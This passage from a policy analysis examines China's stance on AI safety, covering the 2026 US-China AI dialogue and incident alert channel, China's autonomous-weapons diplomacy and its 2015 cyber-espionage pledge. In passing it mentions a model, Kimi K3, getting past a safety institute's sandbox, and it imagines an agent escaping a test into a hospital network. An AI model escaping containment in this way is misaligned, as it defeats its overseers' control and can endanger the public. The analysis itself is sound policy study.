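| UN resolution, July 2024 | Training, technical cooperation, open markets | General language on safe AI; nothing on military AI | No |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Most of the 13 points | Risk assessment, testing and shared threat information, without thresholds | No |
| WAICO, July 2026 | Cooperation and access to Chinese technology | Could set rules in future; none announced for frontier models | Members have a treaty, but no announced system of inspections or penalties for dangerous models |

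China has found many governments that lack even one large data centre. They have good reason to worry more about being left out of AI than about losing control of it, so China's emphasis on access isn't necessarily a distraction from safety. But everything China offers them also wins it customers and votes at the UN, so the offers are weak evidence of what it would sacrifice.

### The refusal of September 2026

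On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "worldwide pacing of the frontier", meaning slower development of the most capable models. He said this would require China's cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for moderation.

Chinese state media responded within two days. Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook" on 13 September and said its real purpose was to curb Chinese AI. The next day, China Daily described the three men's calls as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Channel NewsAsia reported that the paper also compared them to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, warned the same day that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance.

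On 15 September Guo took quite a different tone, saying that AI's speed made it more important to strengthen safeguards promptly and prevent AI from getting out of control, according to PTI. He also said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the UN should play the main role.

Guo's two answers are consistent, because a government can think AI is dangerous and also think Anthropic shouldn't write the rules. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), sees more common ground between Amodei and Beijing than people might assume, and the third AI Safety Governance Framework supports his view.

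Beijing also had good reason to distrust the offer, because Amodei wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and still supported export controls on advanced chips. Some analysts already regard those controls as a slowdown Washington has imposed on China alone. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told reporters that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, because Beijing sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

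### Who would gain from a slowdown

Whether a slowdown preserves the American lead depends on how it works. CAISI estimated that a leading Chinese model was about eight months behind. If every developer worked at half speed, Chinese companies would need about 16 months to reach today's American level, and American companies would have advanced further by then. A complete freeze would be worse for China, since its companies would stay eight months behind for as long as the freeze lasted.

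If governments instead banned building models more capable than today's best, Chinese companies could keep working at full speed and catch up in eight months while American companies waited. Such a ceiling would therefore suit China much better than a speed limit, but inspectors would have to be able to tell how capable an unreleased model was.

The Chinese government would probably have rejected Amodei's version whether or not it was worried about AI's risks, so the refusal is very weak evidence about its priorities. It is more informative that Beijing didn't publicly respond with a ceiling, such as a limit on the computing power used in training, or a shared rule that developers must test models for dangerous abilities before release. It also didn't propose the independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic had suggested.

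The lack of a counter-offer is also slightly hard to explain if China's safety messaging is positioning. Proposing a ceiling would have made China look responsible, and Washington would almost certainly have rejected it, so Beijing could have gained credit without accepting a limit. Chinese leaders may not want to be bound by any limit, even a favourable one, because they hope their companies will surpass today's American level. Or the party may dislike the inspections a ceiling would require more than it dislikes the risk from AI. Officials may also not have worked out a position, since they had less than two weeks before Xi flew to Washington, and they may have raised ideas there in private.

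### From Geneva to New York

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement and held no second round under President Biden. That November, however, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

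Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026 by agreeing to launch a dialogue between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first of its kind under the Trump administration. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted the talks because it feared it was losing the AI race.

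Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met in New York on 20 September as part of trade negotiations. State media covered the meeting in one sentence at the end of a short China Daily report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). According to Lianhe Zaobao, the two men discussed a system for notifying each other of major AI incidents that threaten national security.

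China's commerce ministry later confirmed that the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, with He and Bessent in charge, in a statement carried by Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Sheehan complains that Chinese officials who talk to Americans often have little power at home, so having a vice-premier in charge is a clear advantage. But AI safety is now negotiated alongside tariffs, coal and soybeans. Either side could hold back on safety to get a better deal on something else, and a collapse of the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, could end the AI dialogue too.

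### Two accounts of one agreement

Trump and Xi agreed on the dialogue and the alert channel at their Washington summit, which ended on 25 September. The White House published its account that night, and China's foreign ministry published its own on 26 September. The two accounts agree on the main points but differ on several others.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence Dialogue"; the leaders agreed to call AI "super intelligence" | AI dialogue; Beijing respects the American term |
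| Place in the relationship | A dialogue on risks and benefits | The same, but within the trade talks, according to the commerce ministry |
| Timing | Next exchange by November | First session already held; next one in November |
| Attitude to new limits | Trump wants to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and says China agrees | Xi wants AI "always under human control" |

Trump wrote before the summit that leaving AI alone "is China's position also", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to manage AI. He also said that they could jointly prevent its misuse and abuse, according to the Chinese summary of the 24 September talks reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). Neither of Xi's statements commits China to a limit,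 so Trump may have described its negotiating position accurately, even though Xi would never have put it that way.

A social media account run by the state broadcaster noted that the leaders usually promise to "strengthen cooperation" or "strengthen dialogue", but that on AI Xi had spoken of both developing it well and controlling it well. The account took the second part to refer to misuse and loss of control. This tells Chinese readers that the leadership takes the subject seriously, though the difference between two stock phrases is weak evidence that it does.

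The channel Beijing agreed to is a narrower form of cooperation than it usually asks for. At a press briefing on 28 September, a foreign reporter pointed out that China had long favoured broad, multilateral governance, while the Americans wanted something limited to safety and warnings between particular countries, and asked whether the new arrangement was closer to the American approach. Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel and said China was also willing to talk to Washington, Lianhe Zaobao reported. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), he tied the talks to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

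This slightly supports the priority reading, because a government that only wanted to impress the Global South would have preferred to keep the subject at the UN. But a private channel with Washington also gives China the status of one of two AI superpowers, which is worth having for its own sake.

### What the alert channel could cost

Bessent has said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Neither government has said what counts as an incident or what each must tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

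These details determine whether agreeing to the channel would be good evidence that Beijing takes AI accidents seriously. Suppose an agent built by a Chinese company escaped from a test and got into an American hospital's network. If the channel only gave Beijing a number to call, officials could wait to see whether anyone traced the attack. They would call when it helped them, for example to persuade Washington that the Chinese army wasn't responsible. If the agreement required them to report within a day, they would have to admit a Chinese failure while they could still hope to hide it. Few governments would accept that rule unless they thought unreported accidents were dangerous.

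China probably has enough information to comply with such a rule in many cases, because its network operators must already report serious incidents to the authorities. But laboratories may not have to report failed escape attempts, which would be among the most useful information for the two governments to share.

The channel would also need people at each end who knew how to respond. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told reporters in September that neither government seemed prepared for a loss-of-control incident. Su thought China's central control over infrastructure and business might help it respond to a disaster better than the United States could. That may be true inside China, but central control wouldn't help much with a model running on servers in other countries.

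Bessent has mentioned a more ambitious agenda for later talks. After the September summit he said they could cover responses to uncontrollable agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China's own mandatory tests leave out these severe risks. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. If Chinese regulators took part seriously, they might learn of tests they could add to the CAC's filing system.

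### What Shenzhen produced

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He had said much the same in September.

The alert channel had made little visible progress. In September, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported an agreement to "establish" it. Two months later, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement in principle to "explore" a notification mechanism and said its scope and operation were still unclear. It is also uncertain whether officials held the next session of the dialogue before the end of November, as they had promised. Sun Chenghao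 of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that a key test of the summits was whether they led to working arrangements, and by that standard the AI talks had not yet succeeded.

The Americans announced more than the Chinese did. Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement on military decisions that Bessent described.

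In the Chinese account, Xi offered only communication and coordination, so neither claim should be counted as a Chinese concession. He may have agreed to more in the meeting, but Beijing could have announced new guardrails if it wanted credit for them.

The Shenzhen meeting shows that Beijing was willing to keep AI safety separate from at least one dispute. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, Washington announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, but its summary of the meeting didn't mention the chips, and Xi still asked for cooperation on AI risks. In July 2024, by contrast, China suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan. But Xi had other reasons to avoid an argument in Shenzhen, because he was the host and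 wanted the trade truce to last.

### What Washington did in the same months

The US government was at least as hostile to limits as the Chinese one. On 14 September, the day China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering, Trump compared the warnings about AI to a "global warming scam" and wrote, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" After the Washington summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that he put the American lead at a year or more and said he wasn't "looking to open it up". HeadTopics' *APEC Summit 2026* (2026) reported that he promised in Shenzhen to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. He announced joint guardrails only a day or two later.

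| Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Would it slow frontier development? | Rejected the American companies' proposal | Trump refused to put on "brakes" |
| Has it offered a checkable limit on its own developers? | Not in public | Not in public |
| Does it want global AI rules? | Yes, through the UN, along with its own organisation | No |
| Did it agree to the alert channel? | Yes | Yes, and Bessent pushed for it before the summit |
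| What did it do about technology exports that autumn? | Proposed controls on AI models and tools | Tightened controls on chips |

China sounds more cooperative than the United States, and on global rules it is, though the rules it has proposed so far wouldn't require much of it. The United States refuses to support even those, but Bessent has been more specific than any Chinese official about what the two countries should discuss. The calls for a slowdown came from American companies, and the American president rejected them as firmly as Beijing did.

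American refusals also make it harder to tell why China refuses. Even a Chinese leader who feared losing control of AI would hesitate to hold back his own companies while Trump promised to press ahead, because China would still face the danger, and from a weaker position.

China could offer to test its most capable models for severe risks, or to stop at an agreed capability level, on condition that the United States accepted the same rule and the same inspections. If the United States refused, China would lose nothing. China has made a similar proposal on nuclear weapons, calling on the other nuclear powers to join it in a treaty against using them first. Neither China nor the United States has publicly made such an offer on frontier AI.

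## China's record on autonomous weapons

China has spent about ten years in UN talks on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, without accepting a binding limit on its own weapons. These weapons are the closest military comparison to AI that escapes human control, so China's record on them is relevant to the sixth check, whether Beijing kept comparable past promises. China is not publicly known to have broken a promise about them, but it has made so few that this is weak evidence of good faith.

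### The ban that China offered in 2018

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. China seems to have supported a new binding protocol as early as 2016, judging by a machine-written summary of *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016).

On 13 April 2018 the Chinese delegation in Geneva announced that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS. Campaigners at the talks reported that the delegation stressed the ban was "limited to use only", which would let countries go on designing, building and stockpiling the weapons. On the same day, the Chinese air force published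 details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, all of which the proposed ban would have allowed.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas but not its production, and several powers kept stockpiles for decades. A ban on using but not producing autonomous weapons would be even easier to abandon in a war, because the difference between a drone that waits for human approval to attack and one that doesn't may be a software setting.

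A Chinese position paper from a few days earlier was more cautious. According to Lawfare, an American site on law and security, the paper did not support a ban and called only for "full consideration" of how general legal norms apply. It also defined the weapons by five characteristics, which determine how much the ban would cover.

### One drone and five characteristics

Suppose an army uses a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles an area until it finds a target. The operator marks out a stretch of road. The drone's software looks for armoured vehicles, selects one and dives at it without human approval. The operator can call the drone back until it dives.

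Most people would call this drone an autonomous weapon. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes such weapons as selecting and engaging targets without human intervention. The table applies China's definition to the drone, and then to a version that has no radio link to its operator after launch.

| Characteristic | Meaning in China's definition | Drone that the operator can recall | Drone with no link after launch |
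|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | No | Yes |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets | No, it looks for armoured vehicles | No |
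| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, its software is fixed | No |

The recallable drone has one of the five characteristics. With its link cut, it has three, and nobody can stop it from attacking an ambulance that its software mistakes for a troop carrier. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, both drones are legal.

China's proposed ban would probably cover few, if any, weapons. To be illegal, a weapon would have to kill whoever was nearby, keep operating despite every order to stop and acquire abilities its makers hadn't foreseen. Few commanders would want to use such a weapon near their own troops. International humanitarian law already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, so using a weapon that attacks regardless of target would be unlawful even without a new treaty.

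The definition shows that Chinese officials were thinking about machines that escape control in 2018, six years before TC260 wrote its first AI safety framework. It describes a weapon that nobody can stop and that improves itself, which is close to what safety researchers fear. But the diplomats would ban only weapons that fit this definition, leaving the army free to develop and use almost everything else.

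### Acceptable and unacceptable weapons

In its 2022 working paper, China proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. The unacceptable weapons have the same five characteristics, which China treats as a set, though it says the list is not complete. If a weapon must have every listed characteristic to be banned, each addition would narrow the ban.

China asks that acceptable weapons be secure, reliable, manageable and in line with international law. This improves on the 2018 offer, which had no separate rules for weapons outside the ban. But an army could apply words like "reliable" and "manageable" to nearly any weapon it wanted to keep. China also said that discussions of the two categories should stay within the existing mandate of the CCW's expert group.

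Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed a similar division that year, in a paper described in the *CCW Report* of Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. They would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and require "appropriate human control" over the rest. This ban is also narrow. A general could say that the drone without a link was still under human control because an officer chose the road and the time. But the drone would at least be open to dispute under the European proposal, while under China's definition it is plainly acceptable.

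The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict and on any that target people directly. A drone that targeted soldiers instead of vehicles would fall under this ban even if its operators could recall it.

### Votes and summit texts

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and its second a year later, according to the text of its third, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The 2024 resolution passed its committee stage by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, and set up talks in New York open to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*.

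A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has produced non-binding texts. The table compares the positions of China, the United States and Russia on these texts and on the UN votes of 2025 and 2026. The 2025 votes come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and the 2026 vote from The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Totals show votes for, against and abstentions.

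| Text | Total | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN, autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Abstained | Against | Against |
| UN, AI in the military domain, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against | Against |
| UN, AI in nuclear command systems, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Did not oppose | Against | Against |
| UN, negotiations on autonomous weapons, October 2026 | 163–5–9 | Abstained | Against | Against |
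| The Hague summit, "Call to Action", 2023 | More than 50 states | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Seoul summit, "Blueprint for Action", 2024 | More than 60 states | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña summit, "Pathways to Action", 2026 | 45 states | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

China's votes on autonomous weapons resolutions were less hostile to limits than American or Russian ones. But the resolutions passed by huge margins anyway, so abstaining let China avoid offending the many developing countries that wanted them without committing its military to anything. In November 2025, a few weeks before it abstained, China told CCW members in a paper that its approach to military AI had been consistently "responsible and constructive".

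China's refusals at the summits are harder to explain. The text from A Coruña contained 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and robust testing, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Governments would share information about their oversight of these weapons only "where consistent with national security", so Beijing could have signed without revealing any secrets. A government that mainly wanted a good reputation should have signed. REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) was meant to put the principles of the two earlier summits into practice, and perhaps Beijing objected to even small steps towards doing so. It may also have disliked a process led by American allies.

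Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration at first, though the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that it was the first of the three texts to lack support from both China and the United States.

### What happened in Geneva in 2026

In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to an AFP report published by Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The expert group worked by consensus, so China could have blocked the text but did not. The agreement left open whether any future rules would be binding.

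When the CCW's members met in November, Russia held up the agenda on the first day, and the conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian, reported that China was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one. A month earlier, China had abstained on the UN resolution calling for negotiations. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this kind of position "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

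Beijing risked little by publicly supporting a protocol in Geneva, because it could rely on others to stop it. Any of the CCW's 128 members can block a decision, Russia was already resisting, and the members haven't adopted a new weapons law in 30 years. A better test of China's support would be whether it accepted a definition that covered the recallable drone if Russia and the United States dropped their objections.

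### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most concrete commitment a Chinese leader has made on military AI. Nobody can verify it, but there are good reasons to believe it. Neither country gains if a machine starts a nuclear war by mistake. Xi also presumably wants to decide for himself whether to use nuclear weapons, so he gives up almost nothing by making the promise.

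The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the systems that inform it. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports experts' fears that false or corrupted data could "poison" AI in nuclear command systems and lead to a hasty launch. If a leader ordered a launch because of a false AI warning that missiles would land in ten minutes, a human would still have made the decision, as the two presidents promised.

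The UN resolution of December 2025 was broader, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, and China did not. The American vote came under Trump, but it suggests that a nuclear power can much more easily accept the Lima statement about the decision to use nuclear weapons than a rule about the systems behind that decision.

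### Did China draw the definition to protect its own weapons?

Critics think it did. Lawfare called the 2018 definition very narrow, with many exclusions, and the air force's swarm contest shows that the Chinese military was already interested in what the diplomats proposed to leave legal. In 2019, US defence secretary Mark Esper said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. Esper represented a rival power, and the sellers may have exaggerated. But even if the drones worked as advertised, selling them would not have broken the ban China had offered.

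There is no good public evidence that China has used a fully autonomous weapon to kill anyone. It is difficult to prove more than China's interest in such weapons and its work to develop them. Public information often doesn't show how far humans were involved in a particular attack, as A News points out, and a drone's appearance in a parade or a brochure reveals even less about its software.

China's defenders can reply that other powers avoid limits too. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the rules that about 100 countries wanted. RBC-Ukraine reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, and that the United States suggested taking five years to agree on a mandate. At an earlier session, American and Russian delegates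 removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike. China's reluctance is therefore normal for a country with a large arms industry, and doesn't show that it is less sincere than other powers.

There is also a serious argument that a ban without inspections favours cheaters. Suppose two armies agree that a person must approve every strike. Approval takes time and needs a radio link that the enemy can jam, so an army that secretly drops the requirement gains an advantage. Inspectors couldn't rule this out, because the army could change its drones' software after they left. A government that sincerely wanted a ban might still refuse to sign one that couldn't be verified.

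But this argument is a weak defence of China's position, because China itself proposed a ban, with no known proposal for verifying it. Such a ban is safe to offer if no army wants the banned weapons, since a rival would gain little by cheating. The narrow definition makes more sense as a way for China to support a ban without giving up weapons it wants than as a response to cheating. It could also have been an attempt to get sceptical powers to agree on something small before moving to harder cases, but China's definition was just as narrow four years later.

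On the sixth check, the positioning reading implies that Beijing will keep promises that require little of it, and nearly everything China has offered on autonomous weapons is a promise of that kind. Its refusal to sign the summit texts is weak evidence against that reading. The state-control reading implies that Beijing will resist promises that let outsiders inspect or limit the state. This fits the whole record fairly well, but it also fits the American and Russian records.

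### What carries over to civilian AI

The most useful lesson is to test a ban's definitions against actual models. Suppose Beijing proposed an international ban on "uncontrollable" AI that applied only to a model that met all three of these conditions: it copied itself, improved itself and could not be switched off. Kimi K3 got past a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, but that alone would not put it under the ban. A definition that required only one of these conditions would be much stronger.

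The distinction between use and development matters even more for frontier models than for weapons. An autonomous drone is mainly dangerous once an army deploys it, but a frontier model can escape during testing. A ban limited to use would not cover this danger, and China's main rule on generative AI doesn't cover it either.

The weapons record may still make Beijing look less willing to restrain civilian AI than it is. An army can want a weapon that attacks without approval, because speed wins battles. No government benefits from a model that its own engineers can't control, so Beijing has a selfish reason to prevent loss of control, but no similar reason to give up autonomous weapons. It can also impose limits on Alibaba or Moonshot without limiting its own army. This argument is weaker for limits that would slow Chinese companies down, because Beijing would then fear falling behind a rival,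 as it does with drones.

Civilian AI is also easier to check than military AI in some respects. British and American testers could examine Kimi K3 because Moonshot had published it, but foreign inspectors have no access to the Chinese army's targeting software. Training a frontier model also takes a large data centre, which is harder to hide than a change to a drone's settings. Outsiders would still struggle to test unreleased Chinese models, so an agreement covering them would need access that China has not offered for its weapons.

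## China's record on cyber commitments

The sixth check is whether Beijing kept comparable past promises. In September 2015 Xi promised that his government would not hack foreign companies to help Chinese ones compete. Break-ins by groups in China had fallen sharply by mid-2016, but the fall began more than a year before the promise, and by 2018 the US government was accusing China of breaking it. If the American accusations are right, Beijing kept the promise for two or three years at best, at a time when it had to give up little to do so, which fits the positioning reading. Nearly all the evidence comes from American agencies and companies.

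### The promise and the threat that preceded it

Washington pressed Beijing for sixteen months before the promise. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye, recounts the events. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking, the first such US charges against a foreign government's personnel. In April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions on hackers who seriously threatened American security or the economy. By September, newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese people and companies. On 16 September Obama called the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

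Nine days later, he and Xi announced an understanding in Washington. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), each government promised not to carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property, including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The promise covered only theft committed "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

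The *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the same wording, so both governments were publicly committed to one text. The two leaders' 2026 AI agreements lack the advantage of a shared public text.

The understanding did not cover political and military espionage. The Chinese government could still have a fighter jet's design stolen for its air force without breaking the promise, but it could not order or knowingly support the theft of an airliner's design for a Chinese manufacturer. The United States could accept this distinction easily because, according to Obama, it did not hack companies for commercial gain.

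The word "knowingly" also gave Beijing some room to deny responsibility for hacking by individuals. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of everyone in a country of 1.3 billion people, according to the American Presidency Project's transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). Obama accepted the point but kept the option of sanctions and said the question was "are words followed by actions?"

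The two governments agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline. They did not agree on inspections or a penalty for breaking the promise. China's Ministry of State Security was to take part in the talks, and American prosecutors later accused hackers of working with the ministry.

### What FireEye counted

From early 2013 to mid-2016, FireEye studied 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. It counted a "network compromise" whenever a group got into a victim's network from outside. The data came from its investigations of break-ins, its monitoring service and its security products.

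The report covered in FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) found 262 compromises, 182 of which affected American organisations. More than 70 were active at the peak in April 2014, compared with fewer than five in May 2016. A long break-in presumably counts in every month it lasted, so the monthly figures measure how many networks the hackers were in, not how many new ones they entered.

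The number of active groups seems to have fallen too. FireEye tracked about 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, but only 13 broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. This comparison exaggerates the fall, because other groups were active in Russia and the Asia-Pacific during the later period.

Some of the remaining break-ins looked like the kind Xi had promised to stop. In spring 2016 three groups hacked four companies in the semiconductor business, although FireEye didn't see them take any data. Another group spent months inside an American technology company's network and collected files about navigation software.

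These cases show how hard it is to prove a violation. Stolen navigation software could help a Chinese company or guide a Chinese missile, and only the first use would break the promise. An investigator can find out which files a hacker copied, but rarely who used them afterwards.

FireEye's findings also depend on who its customers were, and it acknowledged that it could see more in some regions than in others. But the company sold protection against hackers, so it had no obvious commercial reason to report a decline in Chinese hacking, which makes its report more believable than a similar company's report of a rise would be. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers had also told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its word.

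### Why the break-ins fell

The agreement can't have started the fall, which began in mid-2014, but it may have helped keep the numbers low afterwards. The numbers fell further just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged this drop to avoid bad publicity.

American pressure fits the timing better, since prosecutors charged the army officers shortly before the decline began. The threat of sanctions came too late to have started the decline, but it may explain why Xi agreed to a written promise.

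Xi also had his own reasons to restrain the hackers. He had been cracking down since 2012 on officials and soldiers who used state resources for their own purposes, and some army hackers may have been stealing secrets for private profit. In February 2014 he took charge of a new party body for internet security. The army didn't put its cyber forces under a new command until December 2015, so that reorganisation can't have caused the start of the decline either, though preparations for it may have disrupted some units.

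Better concealment by the hackers is harder to rule out, because FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected. After a report in late 2014 exposed one group's favourite tool, the group replaced it and made some of its new tools harder to detect. But another group attacked chemical companies for two years without changing its tools, and FireEye found no coordinated change in methods.

Some groups also moved to other targets, which would look like restraint if only attacks on American targets were counted. A researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky said one group had apparently stopped attacking American energy companies and turned to governments and diplomats in Russia and other former Soviet republics, according to Gadgets 360 (2016).

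The most plausible explanation for China's compliance in 2016 combines American pressure with Xi's wish to control his own hackers. If he already wanted to stop soldiers from stealing for profit, he gave up little by making the promise, and it helped him avoid sanctions. China's compliance is therefore weak evidence that it would keep a promise that required a real sacrifice.

### The accusations of 2018

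In spring 2018 the US Trade Representative claimed that China had violated the understanding. The State Department was more cautious, saying in July that it was "monitoring" China's commitment and might seek more talks (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). In November the Trade Representative said that Chinese cyber theft had become more frequent and sophisticated since March, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*. That office was not neutral, since it was using its findings to justify tariffs.

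The most detailed accusation came in December 2018, when the U.S. Department of Justice charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. Prosecutors said the men belonged to a hacking group called APT10, worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the city's state security bureau. The group allegedly broke into firms that manage other companies' computer systems, which gave it access to their clients' networks. The victims included banks, carmakers, biotechnology companies and mining companies in at least a dozen countries.

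Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said that the alleged hacking broke the 2015 promise (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). He argued that many of the companies allegedly targeted were in industries promoted by Beijing's "Made in China 2025" plan. This suggests a commercial motive but doesn't prove one, since several of those industries also matter to the military. China denied the charges, and no court has tried the two men charged.

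Some of the alleged conduct was ordinary espionage, which the promise did not cover. The group also stole data about more than 100,000 US Navy personnel, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Two hackers affiliated to Chinese state-backed APT10 accused of breaching U.S. military*.

Prosecutors dated APT10's campaign from about 2006 to 2018. If they are right, the group kept hacking throughout that period, and the decline in hacking that FireEye saw was partly a change in who did it. The men charged in 2014 were army officers, while those charged in 2018 allegedly worked with the Ministry of State Security through a company. The government might have made that change deliberately, to keep stealing secrets with less risk of getting caught, but Xi's military reforms could also have caused it.

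### The UN norms and critical infrastructure

China also supports a voluntary international norm against damaging critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. A UN group of experts that included Chinese and American members agreed on it in 2015, as one of eleven norms for peacetime. Under the norm, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaks its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or interferes with the services that infrastructure provides.

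*Xi Jinping's Visit to Washington*, from Stanford's APARC, describes the understanding between Obama and Xi as including a promise not to target critical infrastructure in peacetime. The published terms contain no such bilateral promise; the two governments only welcomed the UN experts' report.

The norm matters because of two hacking campaigns that Western governments attribute to China. In February 2024, American agencies and their partners in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand reported that a group known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The American agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, because its targets and behaviour didn't look like ordinary spying.

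Salt Typhoon is a separate campaign against telephone and internet companies. The hackers obtained call records and got into systems that American companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries linked the activity to three Chinese technology companies that they said supplied China's army and intelligence services.

The table applies both commitments to these campaigns and to some simpler cases.

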